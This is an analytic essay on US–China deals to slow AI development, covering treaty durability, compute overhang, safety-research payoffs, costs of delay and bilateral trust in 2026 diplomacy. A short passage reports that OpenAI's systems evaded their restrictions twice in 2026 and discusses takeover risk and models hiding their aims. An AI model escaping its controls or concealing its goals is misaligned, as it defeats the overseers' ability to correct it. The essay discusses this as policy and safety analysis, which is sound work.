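The seven agreements in the table had run for about 160 years in total by late 2026, counting New START only until Russia suspended it. Five failed, which is a failure rate of about 3% a year, or a 27% chance of failure within ten years. Without the unusually durable NPT, the ten-year chance is 39%. Both ten-year figures are below the AI Futures Project's estimate.

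This is weak evidence that the estimate is too pessimistic. The sample is small and includes only agreements that came into force. The United States was a party to all of them, so the cases aren't independent. The counting is also generous, because the AI Futures Project counts serious impairment as failure, and by that standard the INF Treaty arguably failed in 2014 or earlier.

AI also differs from the weapons these treaties covered. A small lead might be decisive, as Aschenbrenner argues. Battleships earned no revenue, but every year of an AI slowdown would cost companies revenue that they could lobby to recover. On the other hand, both governments would face a danger from AI even if neither attacked, which was much less true of the weapons in most earlier arms control.

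### What a collapse would leave behind

When a nuclear treaty lapses, a new race starts slowly. An analyst quoted by Business Recorder expected no serious consequences immediately after New START expired, because Washington and Moscow could return only a small number of weapons to service and bottlenecks would slow any larger build-up. If an AI slowdown held back software while chips accumulated, the race could resume much faster once the deal ended, because developers could quickly put the accumulated chips to use (a "compute overhang").

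The Washington Naval Treaty held down the number of large warships, but aircraft engines and torpedo bombers kept improving, so the carriers that fought in the Pacific were far more dangerous than those of 1922.

Forethought estimates the size of the overhang in the slow climb, where software progress pauses around 2030 but world compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, when it would be 25 times as fast, and less than a day in 2040, when it would be about 600 times as fast. These figures apply one rough estimate across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, and something else might slow the explosion long before it got that fast.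 But even a small part of the speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

Two other kinds of overhang make this worse. The slow climb lets researchers publish algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a government that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also own enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, and each might start one for fear that another was about to.

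#### The break-even chance

A government can compare a fragile deal with an open race in the same way as it compared trust with racing. Let s be the chance that the deal lasts long enough to finish its work, C the value of a finished deal, N the value of racing now and B the value of the race that follows a collapse. The deal is better when

s > (N − B) / (C − B)

Suppose a government values a deal that lasts at 80 (C), no deal at 30 (N), and a deal that breaks down at 15 (B). The deal is then worth attempting only if it has at least a 23% chance of lasting. If the risk of breakdown is a constant 6.7% a year, a ten-year plan has a 50% chance and a 25-year plan has 18%, so the longest plan worth attempting takes about 21 years. A government that thinks racing is fairly safe, and so values N at 60, needs a 69% chance, which rules out plans longer than about five years.

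B can also be higher than N. If a deal collapses after three years of good safety research and few new chips, the race that follows may be safer than the one the deal postponed. In that case the deal was worth signing even if everyone knew it would fail. B therefore depends on whether safety research reduces the danger faster than new chips add to it while the deal lasts.

How much risk a deal's end would add also depends on the original danger. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't do much more harm. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the overhang could raise it a great deal. People who are fairly optimistic about a race therefore have the most reason to worry about how a deal ends.

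### Preparing for the end of a deal

#### Data centres that can't be defended

The slow climb puts each country's data centres near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that their owners would destroy them if the deal collapsed. If they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might keep them, or nobody might bother to destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working.

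Davidson doubts that this would work. A violation might take days to detect, which could be too long if an intelligence explosion takes a week. The cheater could copy its models and algorithms somewhere safe before losing the data centres, and might already have disabled the remote shutdown. A third capable power would make the arrangement more complicated. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

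Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a government would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the treaty. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear states from attacking each other, would also discourage China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would respond by destroying China's data centres. The two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild everything quickly. By then, these would make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to lift export controls on some of its chips, and far more companies would lobby against destruction on this scale. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the economy before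 anyone had checked it.

Friedman fears that the exposed data centres would themselves cause a crisis. Nuclear submarines can survive a first strike, so their owners can wait to see whether a warning is real. The owner of a data centre on its rival's border might have to use it before losing it, and either side might seize or sabotage sites during a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests.

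#### Reserve stocks

Each government would also keep an agreed stock of chips out of its rival's reach, so that neither would be left with nothing if the deal collapsed. The relative sizes of the stocks would match the balance of power before the deal. Governments could gradually add specialised chips with a safer model built permanently into the hardware. These chips would still be useful then, but couldn't run anything more dangerous.

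In Davidson's figures, the United States gets 80% of the reserves, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 China would have more than half as much active compute as the United States, but after mutual destruction it would have only a tenth as much. Returning to the old balance makes the deal easier for Washington to accept, since the United States would keep its advantage in chips if the deal collapsed. It also gives China a strong reason not to carry out its threat if the United States cheats.

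#### Fewer new chips

Davidson instead leans towards pausing the construction of chips and chip factories and letting capability grow slowly through better software. There would then be little to destroy if the deal failed. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and that large, inefficient models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones. He is unsure which plan is safer overall. But governments could start with software and add chips later, whereas switching the other way would require them to destroy valuable data centres.

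#### Renewal and withdrawal

Friedman would start with narrow obligations and concessions that each side could reverse, then add outside dispute resolution, notice periods for withdrawal and domestic laws designed to survive a change of leader. A broken promise would then do less damage, and governments could adjust the terms as power shifted instead of abandoning them. Deep Cuts agrees that legally binding treaties are comparatively hard to leave, especially when Congress has approved them and written them into domestic law. The Iran deal lacked that protection, but a president withdrew from the ABM Treaty even though the Senate had approved it.

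If a deal has a fixed end date, each government can prepare for the day it expires. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the United States and Russia used it in 2021. Renewing a deal regularly, well before it expires, would avoid a sudden deadline, but each renewal would give the country whose position had improved most a chance to demand better terms.

Notice periods also need physical enforcement. The ABM and INF treaties each required six months' notice of withdrawal, which is plenty of time when the other side has to build missiles. The same notice would be useless against an intelligence explosion that takes two weeks, unless inspectors stayed in the data centres and the chips remained locked until the notice period ended.

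## What the extra time buys, and what losing would cost

A slowdown deal can last ten years and still achieve little if nobody uses the time well. Before a government asks whether its rival would keep a deal, it has to judge how much a slower pace would reduce the risk of AI takeover, and how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a takeover. Two governments that trust the same rival equally can choose opposite strategies because they disagree on these two judgments.

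### Why years are a poor measure

One *AI 2040* author estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown run as the scenario describes, 50% after a crude slowdown of the same length, and 20% with no slowdown. In the crude version, governments cap compute without exempting safety research, because they can't tell it from research that makes AI more capable. By these estimates, a crude ten-year slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and using the time as the scenario describes adds another 45.

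The estimates are one person's judgement, and the 95% applies only if the plan goes right. A co-author thinks the deal has about an even chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years. If a breakdown left the world no better off than if it had never slowed down, the 95% would fall to about 58% and the 50% to 35%. A breakdown that left a large compute overhang could be worse than never slowing down.

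Much of the difference between the good and the crude slowdown comes from AI's help with research. The author who made the three estimates thinks solving alignment well enough might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, so the plan has AI do most of it.

The research also has to be about the right kind of AI. If the world had paused AI development for a decade before the invention of the transformer, researchers would probably have had to throw away most of what they learned during the pause.

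A deal also makes it easier to choose safer methods that reduce performance. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can check it for signs of harmful plans. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder to check. In a race, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could fall behind. Under a deal, both countries could ban the less readable method and use more chips to make up for the lost performance.

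A well-run five-year slowdown might therefore reduce the danger more than a ten-year pause at a low level of capability. A slowdown that comes too early could even do harm by using up the leader's advantage and the public's patience while stocks of chips grow. Supporters of a halt reply that by the time governments reach an agreement, AI will probably be as capable as anyone can safely use. They add that an international body could still approve large safety experiments case by case.

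### How productive safety research has to be

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a year's delay could achieve. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of losing control, figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

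A laboratory normally spends 5% of its compute on safety, and each month of that research removes about 8% of the danger from every later model. Gan chose the 8% figure so that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, the Project's guess for careful pacing. The other results in this table follow from that figure.

| Delay | Compute for safety during the delay | Compute for safety afterwards | Risk of catastrophe |
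|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% | 75% |
| 12 months | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 12 months | 55% | 5% | 15% |
| 12 months | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 12 months | 100% | 87.5% | 2% |

The risk left after the same twelve months ranges from 40% to 2%. The last row is possible because compute quadruples in a year, so the laboratory can then repeat its original development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. But customers would get nothing for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years.

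A pause lowers the total risk when

m × A > w

where m is the share of later danger that a month's research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, with 5% of compute on safety, the left side is about 0.12 and the right side 0.002 (on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% risk). Near the end, the current model is itself dangerous and little danger lies ahead, so after about month 16 such a pause makes things worse.

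Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves and older findings also lose much of their value. In Gan's example, research is three times as productive by the end, and half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start a year-long pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

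Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator promises to keep each of three companies below a risk of about 1.6% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. No rule can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is 69% as productive, the policy in the last row of the table would meet both and leave an 8% risk.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. In that case, reserving most compute for customers and safety would add about 5 points to the risk, and making researchers wait 21 months before using each new model would add about 17. Both rules are versions of ones the AI Futures Project has proposed for American companies, though its example waiting period was nine months.

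Gan's model represents the rival only by the one-year limit on delay. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. The model's percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they don't independently confirm that a year would be enough.

### How hard the problem looks now

The events of 2026 are evidence on both sides. OpenAI's systems got around their restrictions in July and again in September, and the company's controls failed to stop them. Neither incident seems to have been a bid for power, but more capable agents that behave the same way could do much more damage and might be harder to catch.

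The same incidents gave researchers real misbehaviour in advanced systems to study, which they would not have had during a pause in 2023. AI has also begun to help with safety research, as when OpenAI's agents found flaws in their own test environments during the September pause. This work is useful but unusually easy to check, because researchers can test whether an agent is able to escape its environment. They have no equally simple test for whether a model is hiding its real aims.

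Claude has a leading role in about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, but most of the company's research compute goes to making models more capable, so the figure is weaker evidence about safety research than it sounds. Amodei thinks safety researchers can get much more done with today's models than with those of a few years ago. Gan takes this as a reason for optimism but points out that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

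Estimates of the danger also vary widely. Greenblatt's estimates, which run from 7% to 75% depending on how hard people try, are on the high side. Gan also cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of such a disaster at 5 to 10%. If the risk is only 10%, even a perfect slowdown can't lower it by more than 10 percentage points.

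### What to do with the time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the extra time should go mainly to alignment research done by AI. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, he compares this with a plan favoured by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI to make humans more intelligent first and let them solve alignment. He expects their plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to invent the enhancements, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into software would produce faster researchers, but the technology is far off, and by one estimate fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

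Carlsmith thinks that controls on compute could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years but probably not for decades. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four and a half years. (He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause.)

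He would therefore have governments set a safety standard for each new level of capability and let developers continue when they met it, rather than have one long pause followed by a return to racing. Governments might have to relax the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. But a developer may have to reveal valuable secrets to show that its next model is safe, and there is no inspectorate that both Washington and Beijing would trust with those secrets.

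### What delay costs

While the world waits, people die of things that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

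(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That comparison is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and with very slow progress, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile.

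He also expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his cases the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The plan works only if the system can't escape during the pause and its developers are willing to stop when a rival may be close behind. In Gan's main example, where research is equally productive throughout, pausing at the start is better.

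Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument for acceleration abhorrent. Another critic complained that it would justify killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. Bostrom replied that 97% is the break-even point for life expectancy, not a risk he calls acceptable, and that his later models allow for other concerns. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also said that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a view that considers only existing people, though it might be part of a better one.

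Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. He puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On these estimates, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

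Suppose the current risk is 50% and we ignore the value of the life people enjoy while waiting. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 1.3 points to be worthwhile. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.75%, it has to lower it by 0.4 points. *AI 2040* estimates that even a crude slowdown would lower the risk by an average of 3 points a year, which exceeds both thresholds. So whether safety research works matters more here than which death rate is right.

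Like Scott Alexander, Carlsmith thinks delay eventually does more harm than good, so he warns against waiting for near-certainty. Dangers other than misaligned AI might also grow during a slowdown, for example if existing AI makes it easier to build biological weapons. Bostrom adds that a pause could push development into military projects or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

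### Three ways to lose

The other judgement is how bad it would be to lose to the rival. One measure is how much risk of an AI takeover a government would accept to turn a certain rival victory into its own. If it values its own victory at 100, a takeover at 0 and the rival's victory at 50, it should accept a risk of up to 50%. If it values the rival's victory at only 10, it should accept up to 90%.

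#### AI controlled by a hostile state

The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might give most beings reasonable lives and still lose most of what was possible. A government that stopped moral progress and open debate would never discover how much better things could be. If civilisation spreads through the universe, the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be enormous. Someone who cares mostly about the distant future might therefore think a Chinese victory nearly as bad as an AI takeover, while someone more concerned with people alive today would probably think it much less bad, because most of them would survive.

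A Chinese victory might also make an AI takeover more likely. One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* attributes about half of the harm to this and the rest to a worse long-run future if humans stay in control. According to a commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, China has far fewer people working on AI safety, and their research probably focuses more on false or politically unacceptable answers than on superintelligence. If takeover is the main worry, sharing safety research with China would reduce the harm of losing to it, but it would do little about political repression.

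Those who take a milder view of losing to China argue that a Chinese superintelligence might still treat people well, because China has some checks on arbitrary power and its models are trained on much of the same human writing as Western ones.

#### Whether anyone could reverse it

Dictators die and their successors quarrel, which is reason to doubt that any human regime would last forever. A contributor to *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to...* points out that a system with a 99% chance of surviving each period has a more than 99% chance of failing within 459 periods. But if each period is ten years, that is 4,590 years, and AI could also make a regime much more stable, perhaps by keeping a ruler alive or making sure that each new ruler continued the old policies. By contrast, nobody could count on a misaligned AI growing old or splitting into factions.

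An AI takeover might not kill everyone. An AI that cared even slightly about people could leave them the solar system while giving up very little. Some supporters of slower AI development accept that this is possible but still call it an existential catastrophe, because humans would permanently lose control of almost everything else.

#### AI controlled by a small group at home

Even if AI does exactly what its operators want, those operators may want power. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* describes how automated surveillance and armed robots could help a government entrench itself, and notes that some people fear this in the United States as well as in China. The existing government could do this, or a group could take power in a coup. American AIs might uphold the Constitution, or they might obey a few officials or executives. A government that compares a free America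 with a Chinese dictatorship leaves out the risk that an American victory could also lead to dictatorship.

A slowdown could reduce or increase this danger. Carlsmith isn't very worried about domestic regulation, because a regulator can approve AI models without controlling any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building them. He worries much more about merging all development into one international project, or about the United States using overwhelming military power to impose limits on everyone else. But a race could also lead to a single national project, and leave less time to build safeguards against its leaders.

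He criticises some people in AI safety for ignoring the possibility that restraint would help an authoritarian country win. He thinks permanent authoritarianism is too serious to leave out of the comparison, though he doesn't try to settle how much takeover risk would be worth accepting to avoid it.

### The same trust and opposite choices

An invented example combines the two judgements using the earlier trust formula. A government puts the takeover risk at 60% in an open race and 50% if only its rival races. If a race ends without a takeover, it expects an 80% chance of having won. It values its own victory at 100, a takeover at 0 and a deal that ends safely at 80. The table shows how much it must trust its rival before it prefers a deal.

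| | Rival's victory without a takeover is worth 50 | Rival's victory without a takeover is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A kept deal lowers the takeover risk to 10% | 23% | 41% |
| A kept deal lowers the takeover risk to 45% | 58% | 71% |

Suppose two officials both think the rival is 50% likely to comply with a deal to slow down. The first thinks safety research would work well and that losing to the rival would be bad but tolerable. That official needs the chance of compliance to be at least 23%, so chooses the deal. The second thinks the extra time would achieve little and that losing would be almost as bad as a takeover. That official needs at least 71%, so chooses to race. Evidence about whether alignment research works could lead them to agree, but better intelligence about the rival's honesty might not.

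At 50% trust, the choice in this example depends only on how useful the time would be. At 30%, the government prefers the deal only if it thinks the time would be very useful and the rival's victory would be tolerable.

The danger at home can also change the government's choice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that winning would leave a small group in permanent control, which the government considers as bad as losing to the rival. If it values its own victory at 100 without this danger and the rival's victory at 10, the danger lowers the average value of its own victory to 73. If a well-run deal avoided that danger, the trust the government needs would fall from 41% to 29%, so at 30% trust it would choose the deal instead of the race.

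## How far the United States and China trust each other

The trust percentages in these examples combine several beliefs. To judge whether the other country would keep a deal, an American or Chinese official has to consider what that country's government wants, how much it fears losing control of AI, and whether it could hold its companies and later leaders to a promise.

The first two beliefs can partly make up for each other. An ambitious government may keep a deal because it fears AI, and one without that fear may do so because it is content to share power. Neither motive helps if the government can't keep its promise. Suppose the American official thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing prefers mutual restraint, an 80% chance that it could make its companies comply if it does, and a 75% chance that later leaders would then stick to the deal. Multiplying the three gives 30% trust. If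 the official were certain of Beijing's intentions, trust would still rise only to 60%.

### How a step builds trust

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models states that don't know whether a rival would return their cooperation or take advantage of it. In his account, a step by one state reassures the other only if a state planning to cheat would be unlikely to take it. The step therefore has to involve a sacrifice, and a larger one for a cheat than for an honest state. But if the sacrifice is too large, an honest state that still distrusts its rival won't dare to take the step.

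Two Soviet gestures show the difference. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, since the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and lost little by stopping. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and pull thousands of tanks out of Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. A government that meant to threaten Western Europe would hardly have made those cuts. Kydd argues that such sacrifices helped convince Western leaders that Soviet aims had changed.

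In an invented example, a government starts with 30% trust in its rival. The rival then takes a step that 90% of sincere states would take and 30% of insincere ones. Trust rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%

The confident government in the earlier example needed 50% trust with good inspections and 75% without any, so this step would be enough only with inspections. A second step of the same kind would raise trust to 79%, as long as faking the first didn't make the second easier to fake.

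A statement does not raise trust if untrustworthy states would make it as readily as trustworthy ones. If 95% of both kinds would declare that humans must stay in control of AI, a state that thinks its rival is 30% likely to be trustworthy should still think so after hearing the declaration.

Asking a rival for a step is also risky. If the rival refuses the step in the example, trust falls from 30% to 6%, because nearly all sincere states would have agreed.

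This calculation assumes that a sincere state can keep its word. If the chance of that is only 60%, as the American official estimates, the first step raises trust from 18% to 34%. A trust level of 34% would be enough for the fearful government in the earlier example, which needed 29% without inspections, but not for the confident one.

### The diplomatic record in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on developing and governing the technology. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) described the next round as the first official talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office.

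After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the governments agreed on anything about superintelligence. The White House fact sheet didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

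Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that, more than six weeks after the announcement, he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

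Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

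The next day Trump, who had previously called fears about AI a hoax, told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. It also noted that Trump was under pressure at home over growing technology outages, which gave him a reason to announce something whether or not he feared losing control of AI.

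Bessent said the talks also produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer, since neither side has said what counts as "major".

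All this is weak evidence of trustworthiness under Kydd's test, because a state that planned to race would lose nothing by joining a dialogue, setting up a telephone line or promising that its generals would stay in charge. Talks can still prevent accidents and give the governments a place to propose steps that require greater sacrifices. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

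#### Different purposes

The governments also seem to want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this difference in earlier talks, held under Biden in 2024. China treated them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate talks, while the United States sent national security and technology officials to manage specific risks.

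China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. If Beijing treats AI talks the same way, an unrelated dispute could end them just when an accident has made them necessary.

### Whether either side has offered to slow down

Neither government has publicly offered to slow AI development. The closest either has come is Trump's remark after Shenzhen that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Rules on safety testing could delay a model by a few weeks without limiting how capable it may become.

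The Trump administration gives three main reasons for refusing. It thinks the winner will gain lasting power, and Trump repeated after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". He also says he won't accept rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. And Bessent argues that Chinese models are already being used in attacks, and that better American models are the best defence. This last reason applies if the United States slows down alone, but it would be weaker under a deal that also limited Chinese models.

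The US government is especially hostile to global governance of AI. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote in September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This doesn't rule out a bilateral slowdown such as the slow climb, which has no world regulator.

China hasn't rejected a slowdown as directly, but its public position is hard to reconcile with one. Officials say that countries should develop AI and improve its governance together. In July, Xi called for "a just and equitable system" of global governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). China is behind the United States, so it has an obvious reason to ask for fairness, which limits that preserved the American lead wouldn't provide.

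Each government talks about safety in a way that fits its own interests. The United States accepts private talks with its main rival but not rules written by other countries. China favours international rules, which might give it more influence and loosen American restrictions. A government that feared losing control of AI could say the same things as one that didn't, so these statements are poor evidence of whether either side fears it.

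### What Chinese experts expect

Chinese scholars quoted after the Shenzhen meeting welcomed it but did not expect much to change. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest of the year's three summits but said it would not change America's choice to compete strategically with China, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, was more hopeful. He told Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that Trump's approach to China had continued despite his party's losses in the midterm elections, and that officials should now carry out what the leaders had agreed. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the same newspaper that the United States needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems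 it had caused, including its latest chip rules. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, so the two men's agreement with official policy is little evidence of the range of Chinese opinion.

Before the May summit, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) proposed judging the talks by whether the governments could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, and whether later summits would confirm the progress. By that standard, the governments had made the procedural breakthrough by November, but little practical cooperation had followed.

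Other Chinese commentators doubt America's motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported claims that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. People who hold this view would see American warnings about AI's dangers as a way to compete, and an American safety proposal would confirm their suspicion unless it also limited the United States.

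Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led it at first. The participants discussed military uses of AI and in 2024 published a shared glossary. Shared definitions matter because inspectors can't check a limit if the two sides use the same word for different things. But taking part requires very little of either side, so the talks are weak evidence of whether either government would keep a deal.

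### Whether either government could keep its promise

At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", there would never be a problem. The Straits Times noted that Trump had two years left in office. Any trust between the two leaders would therefore be of little use for a ten-year deal, since Trump would be out of office for most of it.

Beijing seems to distinguish between Trump and the rest of his government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further chip restrictions, which officials elsewhere in the administration had helped draft. The new Congress adds to the uncertainty, as some Democrats want tighter controls on chips for China, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress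 could complicate policy through hearings and investigations, but that White House decisions would still matter.

China's government is less constrained by elections than the American government and has more power over its companies. But it can also give and cancel orders in secret, and Americans would find it hard to tell whether a Chinese company was disobeying Beijing or obeying a hidden instruction. China's greater power to keep a promise therefore doesn't necessarily make Americans trust it more.

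Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies able to test models, set danger thresholds and authorise a response. Without them, it warns, approval from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Building the agencies would also give each government some evidence that the other intends to follow the rules, since a government that expected to ignore them would have less reason to hire people to apply them.

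### How bad the evidence of distrust is

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, partly closing the loophole that let Chinese companies rent them abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models through distillation. The *New York Times* also reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman linked to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets had leaked.

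All this is clearly evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence that either side would break a deal. Even if both countries sincerely wanted a slowdown, the United States might still restrict chips until there was one, and China might still copy and spy while it was behind. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that the American government is sincere, and that a sincere government would have tightened the chip rules with 80% probability, compared with 95% for an insincere one. The new rules should lower the official's trust only from 30% to about 27%.

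Ten acts like this, however, would together lower trust from 30% to 7% if each gave the official new information. A restriction just before a summit may also lead the official to think that the president doesn't control his own government, which would make his promises less reliable even if he means them.

Military plans also give each side reason to doubt that the promise made in November would be kept in a war. On 30 September, less than a week after the White House announced the AI dialogue, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the United States would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. Both programmes could keep humans in charge of major operations, but faster decisions leave commanders less time to question a machine's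 advice.

### Forecasts, public opinion and games

The AI Futures Project put the chance of a deal at 5 to 20% in July 2026, and Kokotajlo put it at 18% in August, but both forecasts are specifically for the slow climb. The chance of some US–China AI treaty should be higher, because a narrow agreement on incident reporting would be much easier to reach than shared control of chip factories.

The American public may be more willing to slow down than its government. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. But the question was about domestic rules, and people might answer differently if they thought China would not slow down.

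In a 2024 Ipsos survey reported in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about everyday products rather than superintelligence, but the result suggests that the Chinese government faces less public pressure to slow down. An American official might also take it as a sign that China is less afraid of AI.

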